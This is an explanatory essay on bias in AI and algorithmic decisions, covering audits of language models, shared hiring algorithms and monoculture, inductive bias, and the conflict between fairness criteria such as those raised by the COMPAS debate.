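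The size of the shift also depended on the type of call. It averaged 0.015 levels for violence in progress, such as a stabbing, where almost none of the changes had any effect, and 0.207 levels for ambiguous calls, such as a report of someone loitering. An audit that used only violent calls would have found hardly any bias in any of the models.

These averages don't show the direction of the effects, which was also inconsistent. Signs that a man was Muslim made models treat an abandoned bag on the underground as more urgent, but a man loitering at a monument as less urgent. A few models caused most of the second effect, especially Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lowered its rating by 1.7 levels in English. On average, the models rated a call as less urgent when the caller said the man following her was black than when she didn't mention his race. The effect of gender was about twice as large in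 Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about half as large.

Human dispatchers also find ambiguous calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 American calls, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about incidents in progress and 83% of other calls. Those figures don't show whether a suspect's race or religion changed the classification. Nobody gave the paired transcripts to dispatchers, so the audit can rank the models by bias but can't show whether even the most biased model is more biased than human dispatchers.

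### Comparisons with what people write and think

Some researchers have compared models with people's words instead of their decisions. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are". For a human baseline, they used sentences with the same openings from four large collections of web text that developers use to train models.

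In the human text, the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 69% higher after "They are". For the models as a group, the figures were 93% and 115%. But 44 models did not differ significantly from the human average in favouring "us", and 42 did not in hostility to "them". Models trained to follow instructions, like the chatbots most people use, generally showed less of both biases than models trained only to continue text.

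Training could also push the bias well past the human level. After the researchers trained some of the models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the odds that a sentence was negative went from 82% higher for "them" than for "us" to 550% higher. When they removed posts that praised "us" or attacked "them" from one small model's training data, its bias fell to about its original level or below. The study is good evidence that models learn this bias from text, and that the choice of text determines how much they learn.

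Abramski and colleagues measured implicit bias in people and models on a common scale, which avoids comparing people's reaction times with models' answers. They started from free associations, such as "dog" in response to "cat", and linked the words into networks, one for people and one for each model. They then simulated priming, in which thinking of one word makes related words come to mind more easily. For example, if the name of a religious group activates unpleasant words more strongly in a model's network than in the human one, the model has the stronger negative association. Some of the models' biases on gender, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and political party resembled people's, and others differed.

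Stronger evidence that models are more biased than people comes from research on moral dilemmas, in which Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) report that language models show amplified cognitive biases. This is a reason to be careful about asking a chatbot for moral advice, but it doesn't establish that the same models would treat women or black applicants worse than people do.

### How mimicry creates bias

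If models only copied human prejudice, there would be little reason to expect their bias to exceed it. The hiring game shows one way models can develop a bias of their own, by acting on too few experiences. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested two other possible ways, using GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5.

One mistake is to infer a preference from behaviour that doesn't reveal one. The researchers told the models about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, and 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger sum, so these choices are no evidence that people prefer Tenits. Yet the models became more willing to accept a sure payment in Tenits instead of a lottery that paid out in either currency. The effect was about as strong as when people had given up money to get the currency they preferred,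 though it shrank as following the crowd became more expensive. In its written answers, GPT-4o always inferred that people preferred the currency they had chosen. A model could make the same mistake about jobs. If it read that a firm had hired mostly men, it might conclude that the firm prefers men, even if nearly all the applicants were male.

Some tests examined whether models copy behaviour that the source itself calls a bias. Most of these tests concerned loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Researchers express it as a ratio, where 1 means equal weight and 2 means that losses count double. The models read the summary of a scientific review and then decided whether to accept a series of coin bets that could win $6 or lose various amounts. After a review that reported a human ratio of 1.96, GPT-4o's ratio was 1.79. After one that reported 1.07, it was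 1.04, and with no review it was 1.09. Qwen's ratio moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.05 to 1.17.

In this test the researchers had told the models to answer using only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have taken the question to be about the people in the review. In another experiment, they left out that instruction and described an invented study in which people were either loss-averse or the reverse. The models' answers again matched the people's behavior. It made almost no difference whether the study had 10,583 participants or 43, although a result from 43 people is much more likely to be a fluke.

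Models could therefore acquire biases from the published research on those biases. But Yechiam and Tarabeih put the information in the prompt, and a model may respond differently to the same text when it is one of billions of training documents. They also didn't test people, who often follow the majority too. The experiments show how a model could acquire a bias that the people it learned from didn't have, but not that models are more prone to this than people.

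### Whether models amplify human bias

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make the much more general claim that language models amplify bias. They write that the effects are typically larger in models than in the training data or the people who produced it, and that many of these biases grow with each generation of models.

Some evidence suggests that models can be more biased than people. In a hiring game, models stratified more than people did, and newer models more than older ones. Research on moral dilemmas suggests the same. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, the network exaggerated people's bias.

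The research cited as evidence that models amplify human bias covers very different things. One paper is about an image generator, and another is about how GPT-4o changes its attitudes after making a choice. A third, on dialect, is described as finding that models' hidden stereotypes were more negative than anything people today would willingly say. That compares what models do covertly with what people admit to openly. To find out whether models are worse, researchers would also have to measure people's covert judgments of speakers of African American English.

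The claim about successive generations seems to conflict with the résumé audits. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white names about as much as American employers did, but none of the later models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured them significantly. Both results could hold if developers have trained their models to avoid familiar kinds of discrimination, such as marking down applicants with black names, but the models remain prone to less familiar kinds. Marin-Llobet and colleagues could reasonably reply that this is why they want tests of hidden bias, but bias would still have grown on some measures and shrunk or reversed on others.

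Models therefore do amplify bias in particular tasks, but the evidence doesn't show that they do so in general. It also doesn't support premise 4 of the argument from human bias, the general assumption that a model is no worse than people. An employer who wants to rely on that premise needs to compare its own recruiters with the model it plans to use, on the same applications, and to repeat the comparison when the developer replaces the model.

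## What changes when one model makes many decisions

An employer that compares its recruiters with a model learns which is less biased at that firm, but not how applicants fare when every other employer buys the same model. Two ways of deciding can have the same average bias and still affect people very differently if one repeatedly makes mistakes about the same people and the other spreads its mistakes across different people.

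### One mistake at five employers

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to five employers, and each has a probability of 0.2 of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, so that one employer's mistake makes another's no more likely, the probability that all five reject her is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032

or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use one model that errs the same way each time, the probability is 0.2, or 1 in 5.

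Among 100,000 such applicants, the expected total is 100,000 wrongful rejections either way. Independent employers would wrongly reject about 67,000 people at least once, but only 32 would be rejected by every employer. With a shared model, fewer people would be wrongly rejected, but all 20,000 of them would be turned down everywhere they applied.

A shared model has the same effect on bias between groups. If the probability of wrongful rejection is 0.2 for group A and 0.3 for group B, an audit of any single employer would find a gap of 10 percentage points. With five employers deciding independently, 0.03% of group A and 0.24% of group B would be wrongly rejected by all five, compared with 20% and 30% if the employers shared a model.

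### Nine judges or nine copies of a model

Suppose a shared prejudice makes judges' sentences one month too long on average. Each judge also has personal leanings, so their individual biases vary around that average with a standard deviation of three months. The expected squared bias of one judge is 1² + 3² = 10. If nine judges each propose a sentence and the court takes the average, their personal leanings partly cancel, and the expected squared bias falls to 1 + 9/9 = 2.

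A model gives sentences that are two months too long, so it scores 2² = 4. Nine copies of it propose the same sentence nine times and still score 4. The model therefore beats one judge but loses to the panel. The general formula for the human side is

expected squared bias = m² + t²/n

where *m* is the bias the judges share, *t* is the standard deviation of their personal biases around it, and *n* is the number of judges, whose personal biases must be independent of one another. Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Three judges would tie with the model and four would beat it, but no panel could get below 1. A model that was half a month too harsh would score 0.25 and beat a panel of any size.

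The panel has this advantage only if someone averages its members' judgments. Most defendants face a single judge and are subject to that judge's full bias. Variety among employers helps job applicants even without averaging, because an applicant needs only one employer to say yes.

### Firms that share an algorithm

Sharing an algorithm can also harm the firms that use it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a common algorithm's ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each choosing its highest-ranked candidate still available.

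Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, if the errors in rankings meet two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than two firms' own evaluators but leads to worse hires in total than if both firms had kept those evaluators. Each firm still does better by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. The firms hire in turn from the same candidates, so when both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the algorithm's second choice. When they rank independently and disagree about who is best, the second firm gets its own first choice, who is better on average than anyone's second choice. The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough, since a perfect one would pick the two best candidates.

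Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms against many of their critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) cite a later result that when firms can choose freely among shared and independent tools, the total quality of their hires is at least half the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets the paper models. A loss of half would still be large, though Hedden and Raghavan say it can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

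Hedden and Raghavan also point out that one algorithm can combine many opinions. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, an algorithm that averaged every firm's separate estimates chose the best people. Firms using those estimates separately did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. A model that averaged the nine judges' proposals would also score 2, like the panel. But someone would first have to collect all nine proposals, and they concede that this may defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

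### Applicants whom every system rejects

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of how far failures concentrate on the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. Independent systems score 1, while the shared model in the five-employer example scores 0.2/0.00032, or 625. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. In 2023, Toups and others reported homogeneous outcomes in deployed machine-learning systems.

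*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed real applicants across employers, using records from pymetrics. This company has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as trust, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in its database by how they play. The records cover about 3.4 million applicants and 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from 2018 to 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 42% of applications. The researchers count this as rejection, because a position attracts about 2,400 applications and recruiters are unlikely to look at those the model did not recommend.

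Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If every position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to ten positions, 4%, or only about 20 people, received none. These positions share applicants' game results as well as models. The company reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against her at several firms.

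To find out whether employers normally agree this much, the researchers reanalysed an experiment with 83,000 invented applications, described in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021). Among applicants with four applications, 29% heard from no employer, compared with the 33% expected if employers decided independently. The results fitted independence well across all numbers of applications. Applicants were rejected by every employer more often in this experiment than at pymetrics because employers rarely contacted anyone, not because they agreed about whom to reject.

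The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the shared vendor. Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ, and even independent employers will tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they can't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

The researchers also had the company run 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But when the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed similar applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

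Pooling the decisions of many employers can hide racial bias as well. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The first rate is 90% of the second, which satisfies the American "four-fifths rule", a guideline that calls for scrutiny when a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. But among individual positions with enough data, about 11% failed the test for black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants.

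### Different models with similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid repeated errors by buying from different companies, but this works only if the companies' models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

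Such correlated errors were more common between models from the same company. They were also more common between accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company. Some of this may come from the questions, since certain wrong answers are nearly right and better models may be more likely to choose them. Still, a second opinion from another company's leading model is less independent than people might expect.

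Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés, in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, about 20% got none, far fewer than with a single shared model but far more than with random selection. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably poor matches for the job.

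The researchers then limited each firm to one hire and let applicants choose among their offers. A shared model now had advantages. The applicants it rated highly received offers from many firms and could take the job they preferred. Sending 30 applications instead of one made people about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. The shared model therefore put people without the time to apply everywhere at less of a disadvantage.

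### When arbitrary exclusion becomes a wrong

Whether a rejected applicant has a moral complaint may depend on how many employers use the same system. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) begin with a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. They argue that she wrongs nobody simply by being arbitrary. Her rule serves her own interests badly, but she has no duty to applicants to serve those interests well. She would wrong applicants if she rejected them for their race, or perhaps if she broke a promise about the criteria.

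A model can learn rules that are just as arbitrary. Suppose the few graduates of Williams College in a lender's old records all happened to default, so the model turns down every later graduate. A graduate can borrow elsewhere if only one lender uses the model, but she may be unable to borrow at all if most lenders use it or train their own models on the same records. Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of so much of an important area of life requires a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even higher profits for lenders may not be a sufficient one. This wrong can occur even when a model passes the usual tests of fairness between groups, because the people it excludes need not share a race or sex.

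They propose adding randomness. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and one model finds nine of them but misses Juan, while another finds nine but misses Alice. The models are equally accurate, so an employer loses no accuracy by choosing between them at random for each decision, and neither Juan nor Alice is rejected everywhere. This works only if equally good models miss different people, and the results of Kim and colleagues give some reason to doubt that language models do.

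Hedden and Raghavan reject the argument from exclusion. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. A firm whose favourite has already taken another job moves down its list, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. Sharing also isn't obviously worse for disadvantaged groups. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the very bottom, a single shared one would be sure to exclude a whole group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm were that biased, only a mixture could exclude a whole group, and only by chance.

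This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that shared algorithms raise unemployment, but a weaker one to Creel and Hellman. They object that one institution after another makes the same error about the same person, which can happen even if the number of jobs never changes. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, so different people would lose out over time. The pymetrics models respond more slowly, since they reuse old game results for most of a year. They also apply a fixed cut-off, and an employer with thousands of applications may never need to consider anyone below it.

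The reply also depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan accept that one actor could win every film prize, so a shared ranking could exclude more actors from winning. A chatbot's answers aren't scarce, so if it describes a religion unfairly, it can do so in every conversation, with no fixed total to limit the harm.

### A bias that appears only in groups

Copies of a model can also develop a shared bias by interacting. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents running on the same language model. In each round, two agents each picked one of ten letters without consulting each other. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

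Every group settled on a single letter. If the agents had no preferences, each letter should have won equally often, but some won much more than others. Yet for two of the four models, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, before they had any history.

A simpler version with two letters, M and Q, helps explain this. Agents nearly always repeated a successful choice and switched after a failure. After one particular history of two failed rounds, they chose M 85% of the time, but when the letters in that history were swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. A slight bias like this made one letter more likely to succeed, and each success reinforced the bias.

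Individual agents were therefore biased, but only in situations that a test of their first choices could not create. A preference for a letter harms no one, and Ashery and colleagues didn't test prejudice. Still, a developer who tests a hiring agent on single questions could miss a bias that develops once many copies react to each other's decisions.

### Whether people share their prejudices too

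Defenders of a widely used model can reply that human prejudice is also shared across institutions. Kline and colleagues report an average gap of 2.1 percentage points against black names in their experiment, with a standard deviation between companies of 1.9 points. By the formula used for the judges, the expected squared bias is 2.1² + 1.9², or about 8, for one company chosen at random, and 2.1², or about 4.4, for the average of a great many. More than half of the squared bias is therefore shared. A model with a gap of 2 points would have a squared bias of 4, slightly less than that of the average of all the companies.

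But people don't share their prejudices as evenly as copies of a model do, as the reply requires. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts, so black applicants could find many other employers with smaller gaps. If every company adopted the model, they would all have a gap of 2 points. Companies with the same prejudice against a group may also reject different members of it, as Bommasani and colleagues pointed out in 2022, whereas copies of a model reject the same ones.

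### Consistency and correction

Another reply is that a model's consistency removes noise. For someone assigned one judge at random, the differences between judges are noise, and in the example they account for 9 of the 10 points of expected squared bias. The model has a lower expected squared bias than a single judge because it removes those differences, even though its own bias is twice the bias the judges share.

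This reply assumes that each person faces only one decision. An applicant who can try elsewhere may be better off with inconsistent employers, because the next one might disagree with the last. The reply also assumes that the decision-makers have nothing more to learn. Hedden and Raghavan proved that when everyone picks whichever of two options has done better so far, a group that shares one record is more likely to miss the better option in the long run than a group that keeps several separate records. A run of bad luck can make everyone who shares the record abandon the better option at once. Hedden and Raghavan call this perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms. An algorithm that sometimes chooses an option in order to learn more about it, like the one Li and colleagues tested on hiring records, can avoid the problem.

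The last reply is that a developer can correct one model everywhere at once. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when every outcome depends on a single ranking. But correcting a model requires someone to look for the right bias, have the data to find it, and fix it without creating another. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models. Its own researchers pooled all the positions, so they found no racial difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. Outside researchers examined the positions separately, but they relied on data the company had chosen to share and published their results more than three years after the last decision.

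Correcting a shared model can also leave its errors concentrated. If the developer of the model that the five employers share halves its error rate from 0.2 to 0.1, half as many qualified applicants are rejected by all five employers, although the new model may reject some whom the old one accepted. A qualified applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is still about 300 times what it would be if the employers decided independently, each with an error rate of 0.2.

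## Whether any decision-maker could be free of bias

Two mathematical results suggest that a developer can't remove all bias from a widely used model, however often they correct it. The first, about learning, is that nobody can predict new cases from old ones without favouring some patterns over others. The second, about fairness, is that a decision-maker usually can't pass several reasonable tests for bias between groups at the same time. Both results apply to people as well as to machines.

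### Learning without assumptions

Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant: whether they have a job, have savings and have borrowed before. That makes eight kinds of applicant. For simplicity, assume that applicants of the same kind all behave alike. A rule for predicting repayment gives a yes or a no for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. So far, the lender has seen five of the eight kinds.

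| Job | Savings | Earlier loan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Repaid |
| Yes | Yes | No | Repaid |
| Yes | No | Yes | Repaid |
| No | No | Yes | Defaulted |
| No | No | No | Defaulted |

Only eight of the 256 rules fit these records, because a rule that fits can still give either answer for each of the three unseen kinds of applicant (2³ = 8). Suppose one of these kinds is an applicant with a job but no savings and no earlier loan. Four of the eight rules predict that she will repay, and four that she will default. The rules also split evenly on the other two unseen kinds. A learner that treats all eight rules as equally likely therefore can't predict whether a new kind of applicant will repay.

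Most people looking at the table will still feel that it implies an answer. One rule that fits the records is that people with jobs repay. Another is that people repay if at least two of the three facts are in their favour. The new applicant qualifies under the first rule but not the second. A learner that prefers rules with a single condition will choose the first, while one that assumes all three facts matter equally will choose the second. Nothing in the records favours either of these preferences, which are examples of inductive bias.

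The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument in 1980. According to Waters and Honenberger, he defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations "other than strict consistency with the observed training instances". Useful sources of such bias include knowledge of the subject and of where the data came from, and a preference for simplicity. More data rarely removes the need for such bias. Twenty yes-or-no facts about loan applicants allow more than a million combinations, and few lenders will ever see them all.

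Waters and Honenberger point out that this is a very limited sense of "bias". A lender who knows from other research that a steady income predicts repayment has a good reason to choose the first rule, and her reasoning may be faultless. She needs some assumption, but not every assumption is useful. Of the eight remaining rules, exactly one is right about all three unseen kinds and one is wrong about all three. Choosing among the eight at random would be no better than tossing a coin for each applicant.

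The argument also doesn't show that a learner needs prejudice. The lender has to favour some rules over others, but she doesn't have to treat black applicants worse than equally reliable white ones. Her choice may still affect groups differently. If members of one group often have jobs but no savings or credit history, the second rule will refuse many people whom the first would accept. She can check who would be worse off under the rule she favours.

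### The bias paradox

Johnson writes that "bias exists anywhere induction does". She imagines that Mary, the applicant in mathematics, also applies to a programme that uses software called MatGPT. The software favours applicants who resemble past students with successful careers, and it rejects Mary because most of those students were men. Johnson argues that this resemblance rule plays the same role as the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, since each settles a question that the evidence leaves open. Whether such an assumption helps depends on the environment. Deep-sea creatures that lived by light from cracks in the sea floor would need to assume that light comes from below.

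If all learners are biased in this sense, it is less obvious what is wrong with MatGPT. The philosopher Louise Antony raised a similar problem in 1993 and named it the bias paradox. Feminist philosophers had attacked the ideal of an impartial "view from nowhere" and also criticised men's scholarship as biased. But if nobody can be impartial, it is hard to see why partiality should be an objection to anyone's work. *The bias paradox*, a later discussion, describes an apparent choice between objectivism and relativism. A critic who holds that all AI is biased and then complains that a particular model is biased faces the same problem.

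*The Importance of Being Partial* (Antony, 2022) proposes to keep criticising bias but give up the ideal of a mind without assumptions. Children master a language by about the age of four, even though the speech they hear fits many different grammars. Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, Antony takes this as evidence that they start with strong assumptions about what a grammar can be. A mind that added nothing to its evidence would know less. Prejudice, on her view, comes from using ordinary habits of generalising in the wrong circumstances, and the problem lies in the environment rather than in the habits.

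MatGPT fits that description, since learning from past successes works badly when few women have had the chance to succeed. Antony's answer is most convincing where the norm is truth, because people can often find out whether an assumption misleads them. It is less complete where the norm is fairness, since a stereotype may be accurate on average and still be an unjust reason to reject one person. A developer also has less excuse than a child for blaming the environment, because the developer chooses the training data and much of how the model generalises from it.

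### Resnik's argument about language models

*Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) argues that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers currently build these models. To predict human text well, a language model has to learn much of what shaped that text, including people's grammar, knowledge of the world, and stereotypes.

Resnik illustrates the difficulty with three statements about nurses in America: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is true by definition, while the other two happen to be true. Using the second to guess who is a nurse does no harm, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Training a model to predict text rewards it for learning all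 three patterns but not for distinguishing between them.

Developers then train models further on people's ratings of the models' answers, but Resnik doubts that this can solve the problem and compares it to squeezing a balloon, which bulges somewhere else. A fairly small number of raters apply the developer's instructions, and social norms change. Wearing glasses, for instance, carried a stigma during the Great Depression. Developers also limit how far this training can move a model from its original state, because a model trained only for high ratings can start to produce gibberish that scores well.

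To get from "every learner has some bias" to "every language model has harmful bias", he adds two premises, that human text contains harmful biases and that learning to predict text can't separate them from harmless patterns. The weaker step is from learning an association to acting on it. In his example, the harm comes from using a fact about dresses to guess a stranger's job. But a model asked how many nurses are women should use the association it has learned.

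Resnik's definition of harmful bias also leaves room for a model without it. He describes it as the extent to which a model's output depends on information that the model ought not to use. By that definition, a model has no harmful bias in a hiring task if its recommendations stay the same when someone removes all such information from the applications. (His formula gets this backwards. It takes the inverse of the difference between the two sets of outputs, so a model that ignored the forbidden information would count as infinitely biased. Without the inverse, the formula measures what he describes.)

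It is plausible that every language model built in the current way has some harmful bias in some use, and this is hard to refute because an audit covers only the cases it includes. Resnik cites the dialect study by Hofmann and others, in which models that described African Americans favorably still judged speakers of their dialect harshly. The claim that every model has some bias is easily confused with the claim that no developer can remove a particular bias from a particular task. The résumé audit by Gao and colleagues is evidence against the second claim, since GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender.

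Resnik acknowledges that his argument is not a proof. It assumes a general-purpose model trained on a huge, largely unselected body of human text, with no evidence from anything but text. He also says that systematic studies of harm from biased language models outside the laboratory were surprisingly hard to find. As a remedy, he suggests designing systems that separate a word's settled meaning from what people happen to associate with it. The settled meaning of "nurse", for example, has nothing to do with gender.

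He rejects the reply that people are biased too. Nobody thinks an employee's racism stops mattering because the employee is productive. He says a language model's bias is "a fact about their design, and designs can be changed". People also know more about what to expect from one another than from language models. Many black parents in America, for example, prepare their children for encounters with the police, but families have no comparable experience with language models. So although he calls harmful bias inevitable in current models, he thinks their developers have more reason to remove it than the comparison with humans suggests.

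### Fairness tests that conflict

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed the tool, correctly replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups.

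To illustrate the conflict, suppose a tool assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups. In group A, 50% will reoffend, compared with 20% in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 200 |
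| People flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who would not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway. It is 100 out of 500 in group A and 40 out of 800 in group B, so a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged. Nobody designed the tool to do this. The two 80% figures and the base rates leave no other possibility, as a formula from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, makes clear:

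false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Here *p* is the base rate, *v* is the share of flagged people who reoffend and *s* is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the formula gives 20% for group A and 5% for group B.

A court could insist on equal false positive rates, but then the tool would either miss more reoffenders in group A or be correct less often when it flags people in group B than in group A. To bring group A's rate down to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags correct, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group. It would then miss 400 of the group's 500 reoffenders, up from 100. Raising group B's rate to 20% would mean wrongly flagging 160 people instead of 40, and if the tool still found 160 reoffenders, half its flags in group B would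 be wrong. With better information, the tool might wrongly flag only 25 people in group A without missing more reoffenders, but then 94% of its flags would be correct in group A and only 80% in group B.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS using the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. According to the records, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. That gap guarantees some imbalance in error rates, but it doesn't rule out bias as a cause of some of it. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. They were still 1.72 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

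The base rates may also be wrong. Chouldechova notes that the police solve fewer than half of violent crimes and about a fifth of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may in fact have reoffended. If the police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another, the recorded rates could differ even where the real rates don't.

### When the conflict disappears

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. It set three conditions. The scores should be calibrated, so that about 30% of the people who score 30% in each group reoffend. Reoffenders should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't reoffend.

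A few lines of algebra show why these conditions clash. Call the average score of reoffenders *x* and the average score of everyone else *y*. Calibration makes the average score in each group equal to the group's base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

With a base rate of 50%, this simplifies to y = 1 − x. With a base rate of 20%, it becomes y = (1 − x)/4. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, meaning the tool gives every reoffender a score of 100% and everyone else 0%.

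So the three conditions are compatible only if prediction is perfect or if both groups have the same base rate and therefore the same equation. The yes-or-no version has one more exception, a tool that never flags anyone wrongly. Its false positive rate is zero in both groups, and it can miss the same share of reoffenders in each.

The size of the conflict also depends on the gap in base rates. If the base rates in the example were 22% and 20%, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, and few people would object. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) cites a study by Bell and others of 18 real datasets, which found many models that came close to satisfying several incompatible criteria. This is encouraging for some uses, but Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can nearly satisfy all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions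 are nearly perfect, so allowing small deviations doesn't help when the rates are 50% and 20%.

Whether fairness criteria conflict can also depend on their exact wording. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a criterion similar to calibration but weaker, which is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result applies equally to human decision-makers. If judges jailed the same 500 people in group A and the same 200 in group B, their false positive rates would also be 20% and 5%. A critic who rejects a model because of that gap can't assume that judges would avoid it. But judges with equally good information might have a smaller gap, so the theorem doesn't justify every gap in a model's error rates.

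### Which tests measure unfairness

Some scholars conclude from these theorems that fair prediction is impossible. Hedden quotes Johnson's claim that "There is no such thing as an unbiased program" in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), but thinks it more likely that most of the criteria were never requirements of fairness. Long's *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) had made a similar argument, rejecting equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Long points out that talk of a trade-off assumes that both sides of it matter.

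Hedden's argument uses coins. Each person receives a coin whose label gives its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and eight have coins marked 0.125. In room B, ten have coins marked 0.6 and ten have coins marked 0.4. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, these are the results:

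| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coins land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Tails wrongly predicted as heads | 30% | 40% |
| Heads wrongly predicted as tails | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are right | 75% | 60% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm does not use room membership, and no other method could predict better. Yet it violates ten of the eleven criteria that Hedden collected from the literature, even though the base rates are equal. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50–50. Hedden concludes that those ten criteria are not necessary for fairness. The remaining criterion is calibration, which he supports because a score should be equally good evidence about people in either group.

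The example is convincing as a logical point, since one fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness doesn't require it. It is less clear how much this shows about real tools. A summary of a reply to Hedden, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that his argument does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that the criteria might even be necessary for fairness in some of them. The coin labels contain everything anyone could know about the outcome, while a court's records leave things out and may be less complete or less accurate for one group. Hedden agrees that race is unlike a room number and that violating a criterion may still be evidence of unfairness.

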